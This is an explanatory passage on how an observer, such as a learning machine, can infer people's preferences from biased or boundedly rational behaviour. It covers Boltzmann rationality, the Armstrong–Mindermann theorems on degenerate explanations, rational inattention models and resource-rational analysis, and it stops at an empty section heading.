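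### What a biased person can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every bias they studied except prospect bias, provided that the observer modeled her correctly and saw enough of her behavior. At extreme strengths, the biases often made inference harder.

A rational person may behave identically under many reward functions. If a commuter always takes the road she prefers, an observer can't tell whether she prefers it by 0.1 units or by 5. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes it about 52% of the time when she prefers it by 0.1 and 99% when she prefers it by 5. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies her reward function exactly, while a rational person's policy reveals nothing about it. *Learning the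 Preferences of a Learning Agent* reports a related result for people who are still learning what to do. If an observer knows only that a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero over time, he can't in general infer more than her favorite action in each state.

A short planning horizon can also help an observer infer preferences. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward function they had. The observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the ln 4 = 1.386 expected from guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The log loss for these drivers fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the observer had ruled out two of the four candidates.

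He could learn this only because he knew how far ahead the drivers planned. If he had assumed that they foresaw where the swerve would lead, he might have inferred that they didn't mind leaving the road. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a bias, rather than just limiting the damage, requires a precise model of the bias.

### How reliable to assume people are

An observer who keeps the Boltzmann model still has to choose β, and many researchers set it to 1. In 2023, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when that value is wrong. Their simulated people moved around grids of colored cells, and the observer had 1,000 candidate reward functions to choose from. He learned from people's paths, from their comparisons of two paths, or from when they stopped a robot partway along a path. Before inferring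 what a person wanted, he could calibrate β by giving her a goal he chose and seeing how well she pursued it.

Calibrating β worked about as well as knowing its true value. Using the default value of 1 worked much worse when people were less reliable than it implied, but underestimating their reliability did much less harm.

Setting β too high is dangerous because a single mistake then counts as overwhelming evidence. Suppose the woman who values the shortcut 1.39 units more than the main road takes the main road once by mistake. At β = 1, the observer calculates that someone with her true preference would do this one time in five. At β = 10 he puts it at about one in a million, so he practically rules out the truth. At β = 0.1 it is 47%, and her choice hardly changes his mind. Ghosal and colleagues proved that for any mistaken choice, the probability of making it under the true reward function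 falls exponentially as β rises. If she made no mistakes, her choices would point to the right road at any positive β, and a low value would only leave him less sure. (If her preference could take any value, he could make up for a high β by inferring a weaker preference, but he can't do that with a fixed list of candidates.)

Assuming a low β can make the observer learn less if he also decides what to ask. People often answer comparisons more reliably than they demonstrate a task, so an observer who underestimates how reliable comparisons are may ask for less informative demonstrations instead.

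Adjusting β is also a poor substitute for modeling the bias itself. Ghosal and colleagues gave their simulated people three of Chan's biases. Adjusting β improved the inferences for short-sightedness and attention to extremes but not for optimism, and an observer who knew the true bias often did far better. The most worrying result came from severe short-sightedness, with a discount factor of 0.1. The Boltzmann model fitted people's behavior closely, and the best value of β was nearly the same whatever they wanted. The observer still inferred their goals less accurately than with the true model, because almost every candidate reward function fitted equally well.

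The same group ran a study with seven real people, who pursued five assigned goals with deliberately slippery controls. Calibrating β improved what the observer learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for their comparisons, which were already close to optimal.

A more recent approach lets β vary between answers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, an AI judge estimates how likely it is that a familiar bias explains a person's answer, and the system lowers β for answers that look biased. To test this, the researchers paired sound answers with ones that a known bias would favor, and labeled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On their larger set of questions, a language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.7% after training with any of several fixed values of β, and 67.6% after training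 with the adjustable β.

As in the example of the two roads, a fixed β can't change the direction of the inferred preference. With three biased labels for every sound one, the direction reverses only if the sound label's β is more than three times that of the biased labels.

The labels in this test were simulated, and the gains depended heavily on how well the judge detected each type of bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it did little better than chance. The judge supplied information that the labels lacked, so the method needs a good account of human biases from another source.

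### Options the person never considered

Freedman and colleagues, who described the shopper with the peanuts, also measured how much harm such errors do. Each simulated person chose the best path from a limited set of paths across a grid with lava in it, and the observer was wrong about which paths were in the set. They compared the plan the observer made for the person with the plan he would have made if he had known the set. They scored the difference by the person's own standards, under which reaching the goal was worth 2 units.

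The error did no harm at least half the time. The average loss was close to zero when the person had considered the best path. If she had overlooked the best path but the observer's set included every path she had considered, the average loss was 0.23. If she had overlooked the best path and the observer's set also lacked some of the paths she had considered, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7.

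The worst cases arise when the person picks the least bad of several bad paths. If the observer leaves out the worse paths she rejected, her choice looks like the worst available, and he infers the opposite of what she wants. In one example, she took a long path through a lot of lava because her only alternative had slightly more lava. The observer inferred that she liked both lava and long paths.

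Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that people considered more options rather than fewer. This is only partly reassuring if people's attention is limited. On most mornings the woman driving to work considers only one road, so if we assume she also considered the shortcut, she will seem to have rejected it.

They also proved that these errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the observer is as likely to assume too many options as too few. Limited attention meets neither condition. The woman would choose differently if the shortcut came to mind, and an observer who assumes that people consider everything will always err by assuming too many options.

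### Real people with assigned goals

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers can check an inference only if they know what the person really wants. They decide what simulated people want, but they would have to infer what real people want from their behavior or statements, which is the problem they are trying to solve. However, each simulated person usually has just one bias, in a form the observer can copy exactly, while real people have many, including some that nobody has described yet. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much an observer would gain from modeling a bias.

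A compromise is to give real people a goal and watch them pursue it, as in the Lunar Lander study. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Fifty people then compared pairs of short clips of the van, producing 1,812 preferences.

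The standard model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge the decisions, and prefer the clip whose decisions come closer to the best possible play. The two models' predictions differ when one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall it hasn't hit yet and the other shows a car scraping a wall while escaping a crash. The standard model predicts that people will tend to prefer the first clip, because the speeding car has lost no reward by the time the clip ends.

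The new model predicted people's answers better. Its average log loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for a coin toss. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With samples of 18 to 90, the new model did so more often. This suggests that the standard model, though wrong, mainly needed more data. But the comparison favored the standard model, because the researchers had collected some of the preferences purely to help it. Without those preferences, it did worse than a van moving at random.

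This result is a problem for choosing between models by how little computation they require. A person can add up the rewards in a clip just by watching it. To judge how far the clip falls short of the best play, she also has to estimate how good the van's position is at the start and at the end, which means thinking about the rest of the route. The researchers designed the game so that the best route was hard to find. People probably made rough estimates, but an observer who favored the less demanding model would still have picked the worse one.

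Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to make people's answers fit a preference model. They showed one group the quantities that the model assumes people use, trained a second group to follow the model, and reworded the question for a third. The first two methods brought people's answers close to the model. But an observer must already know the reward function to calculate the quantities, and in a follow-up experiment, people trained on one model did not apply it in a new task, possibly because doing so was tiring. Rewording the question worked for some models and settings but not others.

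In these experiments the payoffs stayed the same, and only the way people turned them into answers changed. A person's planner therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, so an observer who measures it in one setting can't assume it will be the same in another.

### When a more accurate model does worse

People may also behave differently because they know a machine is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she also tries to show an observer what the goal is. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass and pavement are equally good, a literal person uses either, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that sees someone keep to the pavement should therefore conclude that the grass is off limits if she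 is pedagogic, but should be much less sure if she is literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person, in any task where the person and the observer share a payoff. The proof starts with a literal person and an observer who reads her literally. If she starts teaching, the payoff can't fall, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as a change that does at least as well with that observer. If she stays literal but the observer interprets her behavior as teaching, the payoff can't rise, because reading her literally was already his best response.

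They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or subtracted two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path and that the learner's score would add to their own bonus. The pedagogic model described 70% of these teachers better than the literal model did. Yet an observer who used the literal model inferred which tiles were safe at least as accurately as one who used the pedagogic model. A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either one alone, but it didn't improve the inferences.

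A numerical example in the paper shows how better predictions can lead to worse inferences. The example can be recast as a story about nine commuters. Three like quiet, and two of them take a back road while the third takes the main road. Six like speed, and four of them take the highway while the other two take the main road. In model A, people who like speed take the highway two thirds of the time and the main road one third of the time, which matches their actual choices. Model B reverses these proportions. Both models are correct about the people who like quiet. The nine recorded choices are four times as likely under model A as under model B.

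Suppose an observer guesses each commuter's taste from her route and believes that both tastes are equally common. Under either model, the back road and the highway reveal a commuter's taste with certainty. For someone on the main road, model A gives even odds, while model B gives a two-thirds chance that she likes speed. Two of the three people on the main road do like speed, so model B gives the nine true tastes a higher combined probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125 under model A.

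Model A loses because the observer doesn't know that twice as many of these commuters like speed as like quiet, and the error in model B happens to compensate for his ignorance. If he knew how common each taste was, model A would beat model B by 0.148 to 0.128. So an observer who corrects his model of how people think, but is still wrong about what they are likely to want, can infer their preferences less accurately even though he predicts their behavior better.

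## Whether computational limits can separate preferences from mistakes

An observer usually has to infer both what people want and how they think from the same behavior. Knowing only that their thinking is computationally tractable helps him very little. Armstrong and Mindermann proved several theorems about this problem, and an appendix to their paper extends the main result to explanations that must be quick to compute.

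### Any behavior fits any preference

Their first theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would teach him nothing. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the woman driving to work takes the main road on ordinary mornings, but takes the shortcut when a sign at the turnoff points to it. The natural explanation is that she prefers the shortcut but forgets it unless something reminds her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* explanations that anyone can construct for any behavior, shown in the second, third and fourth rows of this table. The last row reverses the natural explanation. The numbers are her rewards.

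| Her planner | Main road, no sign | Shortcut, no sign | Main road, sign | Shortcut, sign | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best road she thinks of, but forgets the shortcut without a sign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The shortcut every morning |
| Ignores her rewards and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Takes the road with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | What she already does |
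| Takes the road with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | The opposite of what she does |
| Takes the worst road she thinks of, but forgets the shortcut without a sign | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | The main road every morning |

All five explanations predict exactly the same behavior. Putting up a sign doesn't by itself show whether she had forgotten the shortcut, because the third row, in which she likes the shortcut better when it has a sign, explains her response equally well. The test works only if the sign changes what she thinks of but not what she wants.

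An observer who knows that a person behaves optimally can learn more about her reward function by changing her environment. Without that knowledge, watching her in more environments doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations, because they already fit whatever she would do in any environment.

A machine that tries to help someone without knowing her reward function has no safe strategy. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the machine must choose between two roads and rewards run from −1 to 1, the wrong road can leave her 2 units worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin would reduce the expected loss to 1, but no strategy can guarantee less.

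### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often dismiss a contrived theory because a simpler one fits the same facts. The standard formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. An observer could use this measure to favor simpler explanations, halving an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

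The planner that ignores rewards looks contrived because it contains her whole policy. But anyone who has a planner and a reward function that explain her behavior can run one on the other and get the policy too. Take the simplest explanation there is, whatever it may be. Add an instruction to run it, another to build a planner that always returns the result, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. This gives the second row of the table, and it is only a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation. The third and fourth rows are just as easy to build. If c is the length of the longest set of extra instructions, then

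complexity of a degenerate explanation ≤ complexity of the simplest explanation + c.

Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that the right explanation and its opposite differ in complexity by at most c, because reversing the planner and the reward function turns one into the other. The opposite may even be shorter. If a driver dislikes time on the road, the right explanation is that she maximizes minus the travel time. The opposite explanation is that she loves long drives and always picks the worst option by her own standards. A programmer could write the opposite explanation as "minimize the travel time," which saves a minus sign.

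These proofs require a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single symbol and everything else was very long. The proofs also don't establish that simplicity would mislead an observer. If c is 10 bits and the right explanation is the simplest of all, an observer who halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit could still favor it over a degenerate one by as much as 1,024 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that the right explanation is well above the minimum complexity. They call this a conjecture, and their arguments for it are informal.

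They argue that the right explanation must include a lot of information about people's mistakes. For example, in an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The right explanation has to get the size of this bias right for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations need no such detail, because under the first two a person never makes a mistake and under the third she always does.

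Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and between people. The people Slovic and Tversky asked about a well-known puzzle involving gambles disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long tried, and failed, to find a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behavior.

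If the observer asked the woman, she might say that she forgets the shortcut unless there is a sign. But her answer is also behavior, and the planner that ignores her rewards would produce the same words. The observer can learn from her answer only if he assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

The arguments for the conjecture show that the right explanation is complicated, but her behavior is complicated too. If her brain contains something like a reward function and a separate planner, the shortest program for her behavior might have the same two parts. The right explanation would then be about as simple as any other could be. Nobody has found a short way to identify people's mistakes from their behavior, which counts against this possibility but is far from disproving it.

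### Adding the time it takes to think

Human minds have limited time, so perhaps the observer should prefer explanations that are quick to compute as well as short. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. If the programs for the planner and the reward function have total length l and take t steps to run, then

Kt = l + log t

KT = l + t

where the programs are the ones that make the total smallest. Leonid Levin introduced the first measure. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. Under the second measure, every extra step costs that much.

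The planner that ignores rewards does well on both measures. It runs about as fast as the policy itself because it doesn't use the reward function. Every other explanation must also produce the policy, so none can do much better.

The planner that takes the highest immediate reward seems easier to exclude. To find the reward for each action, it has to run her policy and see whether she would take that action. This means running the policy twice for a choice between two roads, but 1.1 trillion times for a choice among all the pizzas that can be made from 40 toppings. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the problem by letting the planner read the program that computes the reward. If the program gives 1 for whatever a certain policy does and 0 for everything else, the planner runs that policy once and takes the same action. This part of their result therefore depends on the planner being able to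 read the program, and they only sketch the proof. Their result for the planner that ignores rewards doesn't need this assumption.

The same reasoning applies to tractability. If human behavior comes from computation that fits within human limits, then a planner that just reproduces that behavior also fits within them. This holds for every reward function, because the planner's output doesn't depend on the reward function. So for any human policy and any reward function, there is a tractable planner that maps the reward function to the policy. Requiring tractability therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions.

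It can even count against sensible planners, since satisfying complicated tastes may be intractable but ignoring them never is.

An observer can still use tractability to rule out perfect rationality in hard problems, which is useful if he has already narrowed down the alternatives. If he is sure that a customer either finds the best possible pizza or adds every topping she likes, he can reject the first model when the menu is long and many toppings clash. But he needs some other reason for considering only those two models.

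Armstrong and Mindermann reject some other repairs. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't help, because the planner that ignores rewards can be paired with the simplest reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity also fails, because taking the highest immediate reward is a very simple rule. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations but would allow mixtures of them. For example, the woman might ignore her rewards on mornings without a sign and take the highest immediate reward on the others.

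### What the observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that he can't deduce from behavior. In the example of the sign, two are enough:

- She wants the same thing every morning.
- When there is a sign, she thinks of both roads and takes the one she prefers.

The first assumption excludes the third and fourth rows of the table, where her rewards depend on the sign. The second excludes the planner that ignores her rewards and the one that picks the worst road. Only the natural explanation remains, although the observer still doesn't know how strongly she prefers the shortcut.

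Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. This comparison may go too far, because what a person wants could be a fact about her that her behavior doesn't reveal but other evidence might. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorems concern an observer who learns the reward function and the planner together from a single stream of data.

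### Looking inside the algorithm

The way a person reaches her decision may provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, rather than fold and give up the pot.

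She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and think his confidence means he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

Alice's algorithm might show what she wants. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read these programs would probably say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

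That conclusion depends on knowing what the quantities in the program represent. Suppose the observer finds that Alice calls because Bob looks confident. If she thinks his confidence means he has a strong hand, she wants him to win, but if she thinks he is bluffing, she wants to win herself. Patterns of activity in a human brain aren't labeled "chance of winning," so someone would have to work out what each one means. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the practical way to learn what Alice wants is to watch her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but that this again relies on normative assumptions.

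### Changing the difficulty but not the stakes

Another approach is to make a problem easier or harder without changing what the person stands to gain. If her choices change, her planner must be the cause, provided her wants stayed the same. The knapsack experiments varied difficulty this way and displayed the items' values, but outside the laboratory the observer doesn't know the values.

He can sometimes work them out. In the earlier formula for the two routes,

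P(shortcut) = c / (1 + exp(−β·d))

c is how often the shortcut comes to mind and d is how much she prefers it. Suppose she takes the shortcut on 20% of mornings without a sign and 80% of mornings with one, and that β = 1. If the sign always brings the shortcut to mind, c is 1 on those mornings, so d = ln 4, or 1.39. Putting this value into the formula for mornings without a sign gives c = 0.25. The observer has learned both how much she likes the shortcut and how often she forgets it.

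A small mistake about how often the sign reminds her of the shortcut does limited harm here. If it reminds her on only 90% of mornings, d is about 2.08, so he underestimates her preference but gets its direction right.

The problem is more serious if the sign changes what she wants. Suppose she worries about getting lost on unmarked roads, and the sign makes the shortcut worth 2 units more to her. Without the sign, she would prefer the main road by 0.61 units and would think of the shortcut on about 57% of mornings. This account fits both percentages perfectly. It is ruled out by assuming that the sign affects her choices only by affecting what comes to mind, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*.

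Removing an option can also be informative. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) modeled a person who picks her favorite of the options that come to mind, each of which does so independently with a fixed probability. They proved that her choices from different menus reveal both her ranking of the options and how often she considers each one. In their model, if she prefers the shortcut, closing the main road won't change how often she takes the shortcut, because she already takes it whenever she thinks of it. If she prefers the main road but sometimes overlooks it, closing it will make her take the shortcut more often. But a real driver who finds her usual road closed will probably start thinking about alternatives, so the probabilities will no longer be fixed.

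### Recovering tastes and the cost of attention together

Economists have developed this approach furthest in models of *rational inattention*. In these models, a person is unsure what her options are worth to her and can find out more before choosing. Learning is costly, so she learns only as much as she expects to be worthwhile. The usual cost is a number λ (lambda) times the average reduction in her uncertainty. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that her choices then follow a modified Boltzmann formula:

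P(a) = P₀(a)·exp(V(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(a′)·exp(V(a′)/λ)

Here P₀(a) is how often she expects, before she learns anything, to choose a, and 1/λ replaces β. The easier it is to learn, the more reliably she chooses the better option.

Suppose the main road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and a driver can check the traffic before leaving. She takes the main road on 80% of clear mornings and 20% of jammed ones, and otherwise takes a back road. Running the formula backward, an observer infers that the main road is worth 1.39λ more to her than the back road when it is clear, and 1.39λ less when it is jammed. As with β, he can't tell whether she has strong preferences and finds the traffic hard to check, or weak preferences and finds it easy to check. If she had instead taken the main road on 20% of clear mornings and 80% of jammed ones, he could have explained that too, by supposing that she prefers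 the main road when it is jammed.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) proved a much more general result in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*. Suppose the observer knows a person's cost of learning but nothing about her utility function. Then for any way of choosing from a single menu that her learning costs allow, some utility function makes almost exactly that behavior optimal. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, except that here the planner responds sensibly to rewards and the observer knows how the planner works.

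The observer can learn more if he sees choices from several menus. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that, for many cost functions, a person's choices from a full menu often determine how she would choose from every smaller one. If the driver has three roads and one closes, the observer can calculate how often she should take each of the other two. If she chooses differently, either he has assumed the wrong cost function or her tastes have changed.

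Caplin and Dean (2015) started from known payoffs, which suits laboratory experiments, where the researcher sets them. They found the exact conditions under which a person's choices are consistent with optimal learning at some cost, and showed how to bound that cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how to infer utility and the cost of information together. The method produces a set of possible answers, defined by linear inequalities, rather than a single one.

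*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) gets a single answer by using two features of a choice, one that changes the payoffs and one that changes only how hard it is to get information. Wang applies this to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks. A worker who sees an offer of four dollars to transcribe a five-minute interview knows the pay but not how hard she will find the recording. Higher pay makes the task more attractive, while a clearer description makes it easier to work out whether the task suits her. Wang proves that, with suitable variation in both features, workers' choices reveal the payoffs, how hard it is to get information, and how tastes vary among workers. The proof doesn't require tastes to follow any particular distribution, but it requires workers to know the true distribution before they start learning.

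In Wang's estimates, information costs were close to zero when a task's description made clear both the kind and the amount of work. The average probability of taking a task was 2.62% at the estimated costs. The model predicts that it would rise to 8.90% if those costs were halved, and to 12.87% if workers were fully informed about their payoffs. An observer who assumed that workers were fully informed would therefore think they disliked these tasks more than they do. The model also predicts that fully informed workers would respond much less to higher pay, so the observer might overestimate how much pay matters to them.

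These predictions depend on the exclusion restriction. A clear description makes a task easier to judge, but if workers also see it as a sign of a fair employer, it makes the task more attractive too. The model's estimate of the cost of information would then include part of the workers' preference for fair employers.

In *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) drop the requirement that people start with correct beliefs. They show that with enough of the right variation, an observer can still recover the parts of payoffs and information costs that depend on observable factors. He can also recover people's initial beliefs if people don't differ in unobserved ways; otherwise, he has to assume that those beliefs are not too far from the truth. They find that he can learn very little without exclusion restrictions or much knowledge of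 the model's structure.

This is all consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because all these methods assume that people learn and choose in ways that serve their own interests. A person with the opposite tastes who always tried to do as badly as possible by those tastes would produce the same data.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Few people would take that possibility seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result is a reason to despair. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so people must share some normative assumptions. If researchers could identify a small set of these, a machine might infer the rest from enough data.

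The theorems create a problem for inferring preferences that a similar argument doesn't create for physics. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions, and a contrived law could simply list everything that ever happens. But if two theories agree about every possible experiment, a physicist can use either one to predict the results. The explanations of the woman's driving also agree about everything she would do, yet they recommend different roads. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly distinguishes treating someone as having preferences in order to predict her from doing so in order to satisfy them. A wrong normative assumption can therefore last indefinitely, because it need not lead to any wrong predictions.

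The degenerate explanations are easy to dismiss by assuming that people respond to their own wants and don't try to frustrate them. It is harder to choose when a preference and a mistake are both plausible explanations. A person who turns down a favorable gamble may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds, and people disagree about which reactions to risk are mistakes.

Knowledge of human limits can help with some of these cases. A driver may well have forgotten a road she rarely uses, but she is much less likely to have compared two prices in front of her and misjudged which was lower. But this knowledge of which mistakes are likely goes well beyond requiring that her planner be tractable. A stronger assumption is that people make the best use of the computation they have, though Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it would be easy to apply in practice.

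## Resource rationality as a stronger assumption about the mind

Tractability rules out planners that no mind could run, but it doesn't rule out a driver who ignores or works against her own wants, since she needs no more computation than one who pursues them. *Resource rationality* adds the assumption that people use their limited computation well. If that is true, how someone thinks depends on what she wants, so an observer can learn about her reward function from how much thought she gives a decision as well as from what she chooses.

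### From good enough to best possible

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a sensible way of making decisions has to suit both the world and the decision-maker's mind. He suggested that people do well to take the first option that is good enough, a strategy known as *satisficing*. But satisficing doesn't by itself specify how good an option has to be before a person should accept it.

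Computer scientists later developed a more exact standard for programs that run on limited machines, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called *bounded optimality* in a 1995 paper. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program would make that machine perform better. The standard applies to the program as a whole, including the time it takes, so a navigation program that offers a decent route at once may beat one that finds the perfect route after the driver has passed the turn. A machine can always achieve bounded optimality, even if it can't achieve perfect rationality, because the standard only compares programs the machine can run.

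Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this standard into a method for studying people. For a single decision, the resource-rational heuristic is the one, out of all those a person's brain can run, that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cost of the computation.

The penalty for thinking depends on what else the person could have done with the time and mental effort. One version of this idea is rational inattention, in which people incur a penalty for learning about their options.

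Nobody has to do this maximization in her head, which would be harder than making the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of it, and that the person just runs the rule that resulted. Since experience is limited, they don't expect the rule to be perfect. A resource-rational analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and the ideal solution.
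2. Propose a set of procedures the mind might use to approximate that solution, with their costs.
3. Find the procedure that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

### How many mornings to imagine

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied this reasoning to people who decide by imagining what might happen. They calculated how many mental simulations someone should run before each choice to earn the most reward per unit of time, and found that the best number is very small. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a single simulation is best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action.

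A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a woman can drive to work by a main road, which is faster on 70% of mornings, or a back road, which is faster on the other 30%. Taking the faster road saves her ten minutes. Before leaving, she can take 15 seconds to recall which road was faster on a random past morning. If she recalls several mornings, she takes the road that was faster on most of them.

| Mornings recalled | How often she takes the main road | Expected minutes saved | Minutes spent thinking | Net |
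|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tosses a coin) | 50% | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 5.80 | 0.25 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 78% | 6.14 | 0.75 | 5.39 |
| 5 | 84% | 6.35 | 1.25 | 5.10 |

(Recalling two mornings is no better than recalling one, because whenever they disagree she has to toss a coin.)

Her best policy is to recall one morning and act on it. She then takes each road as often as it is faster, a pattern called *probability matching* that psychologists have long observed and often regarded as a mistake. If the faster road saved 30 minutes, recalling five mornings would be best, and she would take the main road 84% of the time. This fits experiments in which people moved from matching toward always choosing the better option as the money at stake increased.

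Matching can be efficient in other settings too. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) covers 9,000 simulated situations with two to ten options. Decision-makers who evaluated each option once and then divided their choices in proportion to each option's apparent value earned 90.2% of the maximum on average. Those who tried to pick the best option needed an average of at least 16 evaluations to do as well.

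An observer who used the Boltzmann model would misinterpret the driver's choices. With β = 1, the observer would infer from the 70% share that the driver prefers the main road by 0.85 units. When the stakes rise from 10 minutes to 30, the main road's average advantage triples, from 4 minutes to 12, but the inferred preference less than doubles, to 1.64 units.

An observer who assumes resource rationality can do better. Suppose he knows that recalling a morning takes her 15 seconds, but not how much she cares about taking the faster road. If taking the faster road were worth less than about 3 minutes of her time, she wouldn't bother to recall anything. If it were worth more than about 15 minutes, she would recall at least three mornings and take the main road more than 70% of the time. From the 70% share, he can infer that taking the faster road is worth between about 3 and 15 minutes to her.

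### Stopping early

*Anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates toward it, may have a similar explanation. In Lieder and colleagues' model, a person starts from the irrelevant number and repeatedly considers small changes. The more probable the new value seems compared with the current one, the more likely she is to accept the change, according to *Pause before action* (2025). With unlimited time, the starting point would stop mattering. She stops early because further changes aren't worth the effort, so her estimate stays too close to the irrelevant number.

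This could help explain why people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues. Suppose, as a simplification, that a shopper would value a box of chocolates at $20 if she thought about it for long enough, and that each adjustment to her guess halves its distance from that value. Her first guesses in such cases are typically off by $40, so one adjustment removes $20 of error, a second removes $10 and a third removes $5. If each dollar of error costs her 10 cents and each adjustment takes 75 cents' worth of effort, she should make two. If she starts from $60, she moves to $40 and then $30, whereas from $10 she would move to $15 and then $17.50.

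An observer who took her answers literally would think that her taste for chocolate depended on her social security number. If he knew that she made two adjustments, he could work backward:

value = (4 × answer − starting number) / 3

This gives $20 in both cases. But if she made three adjustments from $60 and answered $25, his formula would give $13.33, which is further from the truth than her answer. To correct an estimate this way, he has to know how much thinking went into it.

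### Which explanations the assumption excludes

Once an observer specifies the procedures available to a person and the penalty for using each, resource rationality determines how she would behave under any given reward function, apart from ties. The observer can then no longer pair her behavior with an arbitrary reward function, though he could if he assumed only that her planner is tractable.

A planner that works against her wants is the easiest to exclude. If the driver wanted the slower road, perhaps to hear more of a radio program, she would make the best use of one recalled morning by taking whichever road was slower that day. She would then take the main road 30% of the time, not 70%. A planner that produces the same behavior whatever she wants is also excluded, because a fixed rule can't make good use of her mind under both reward functions.

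Accounting for the effort of thinking also helps rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, which ordinary optimality can't exclude. Under resource rationality, someone who didn't care which road she took would have no reason to spend 15 seconds deciding. An observer who sees her hesitate or look something up therefore has evidence that she cares about something.

Resource rationality still allows one degenerate explanation. The driver who takes the shortcut only when there is a sign might like the shortcut better when the sign is there, and if that preference is strong enough, her behavior makes excellent use of limited computation. The observer therefore still has to assume that her preferences are fairly stable.

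### How closely people come to the standard

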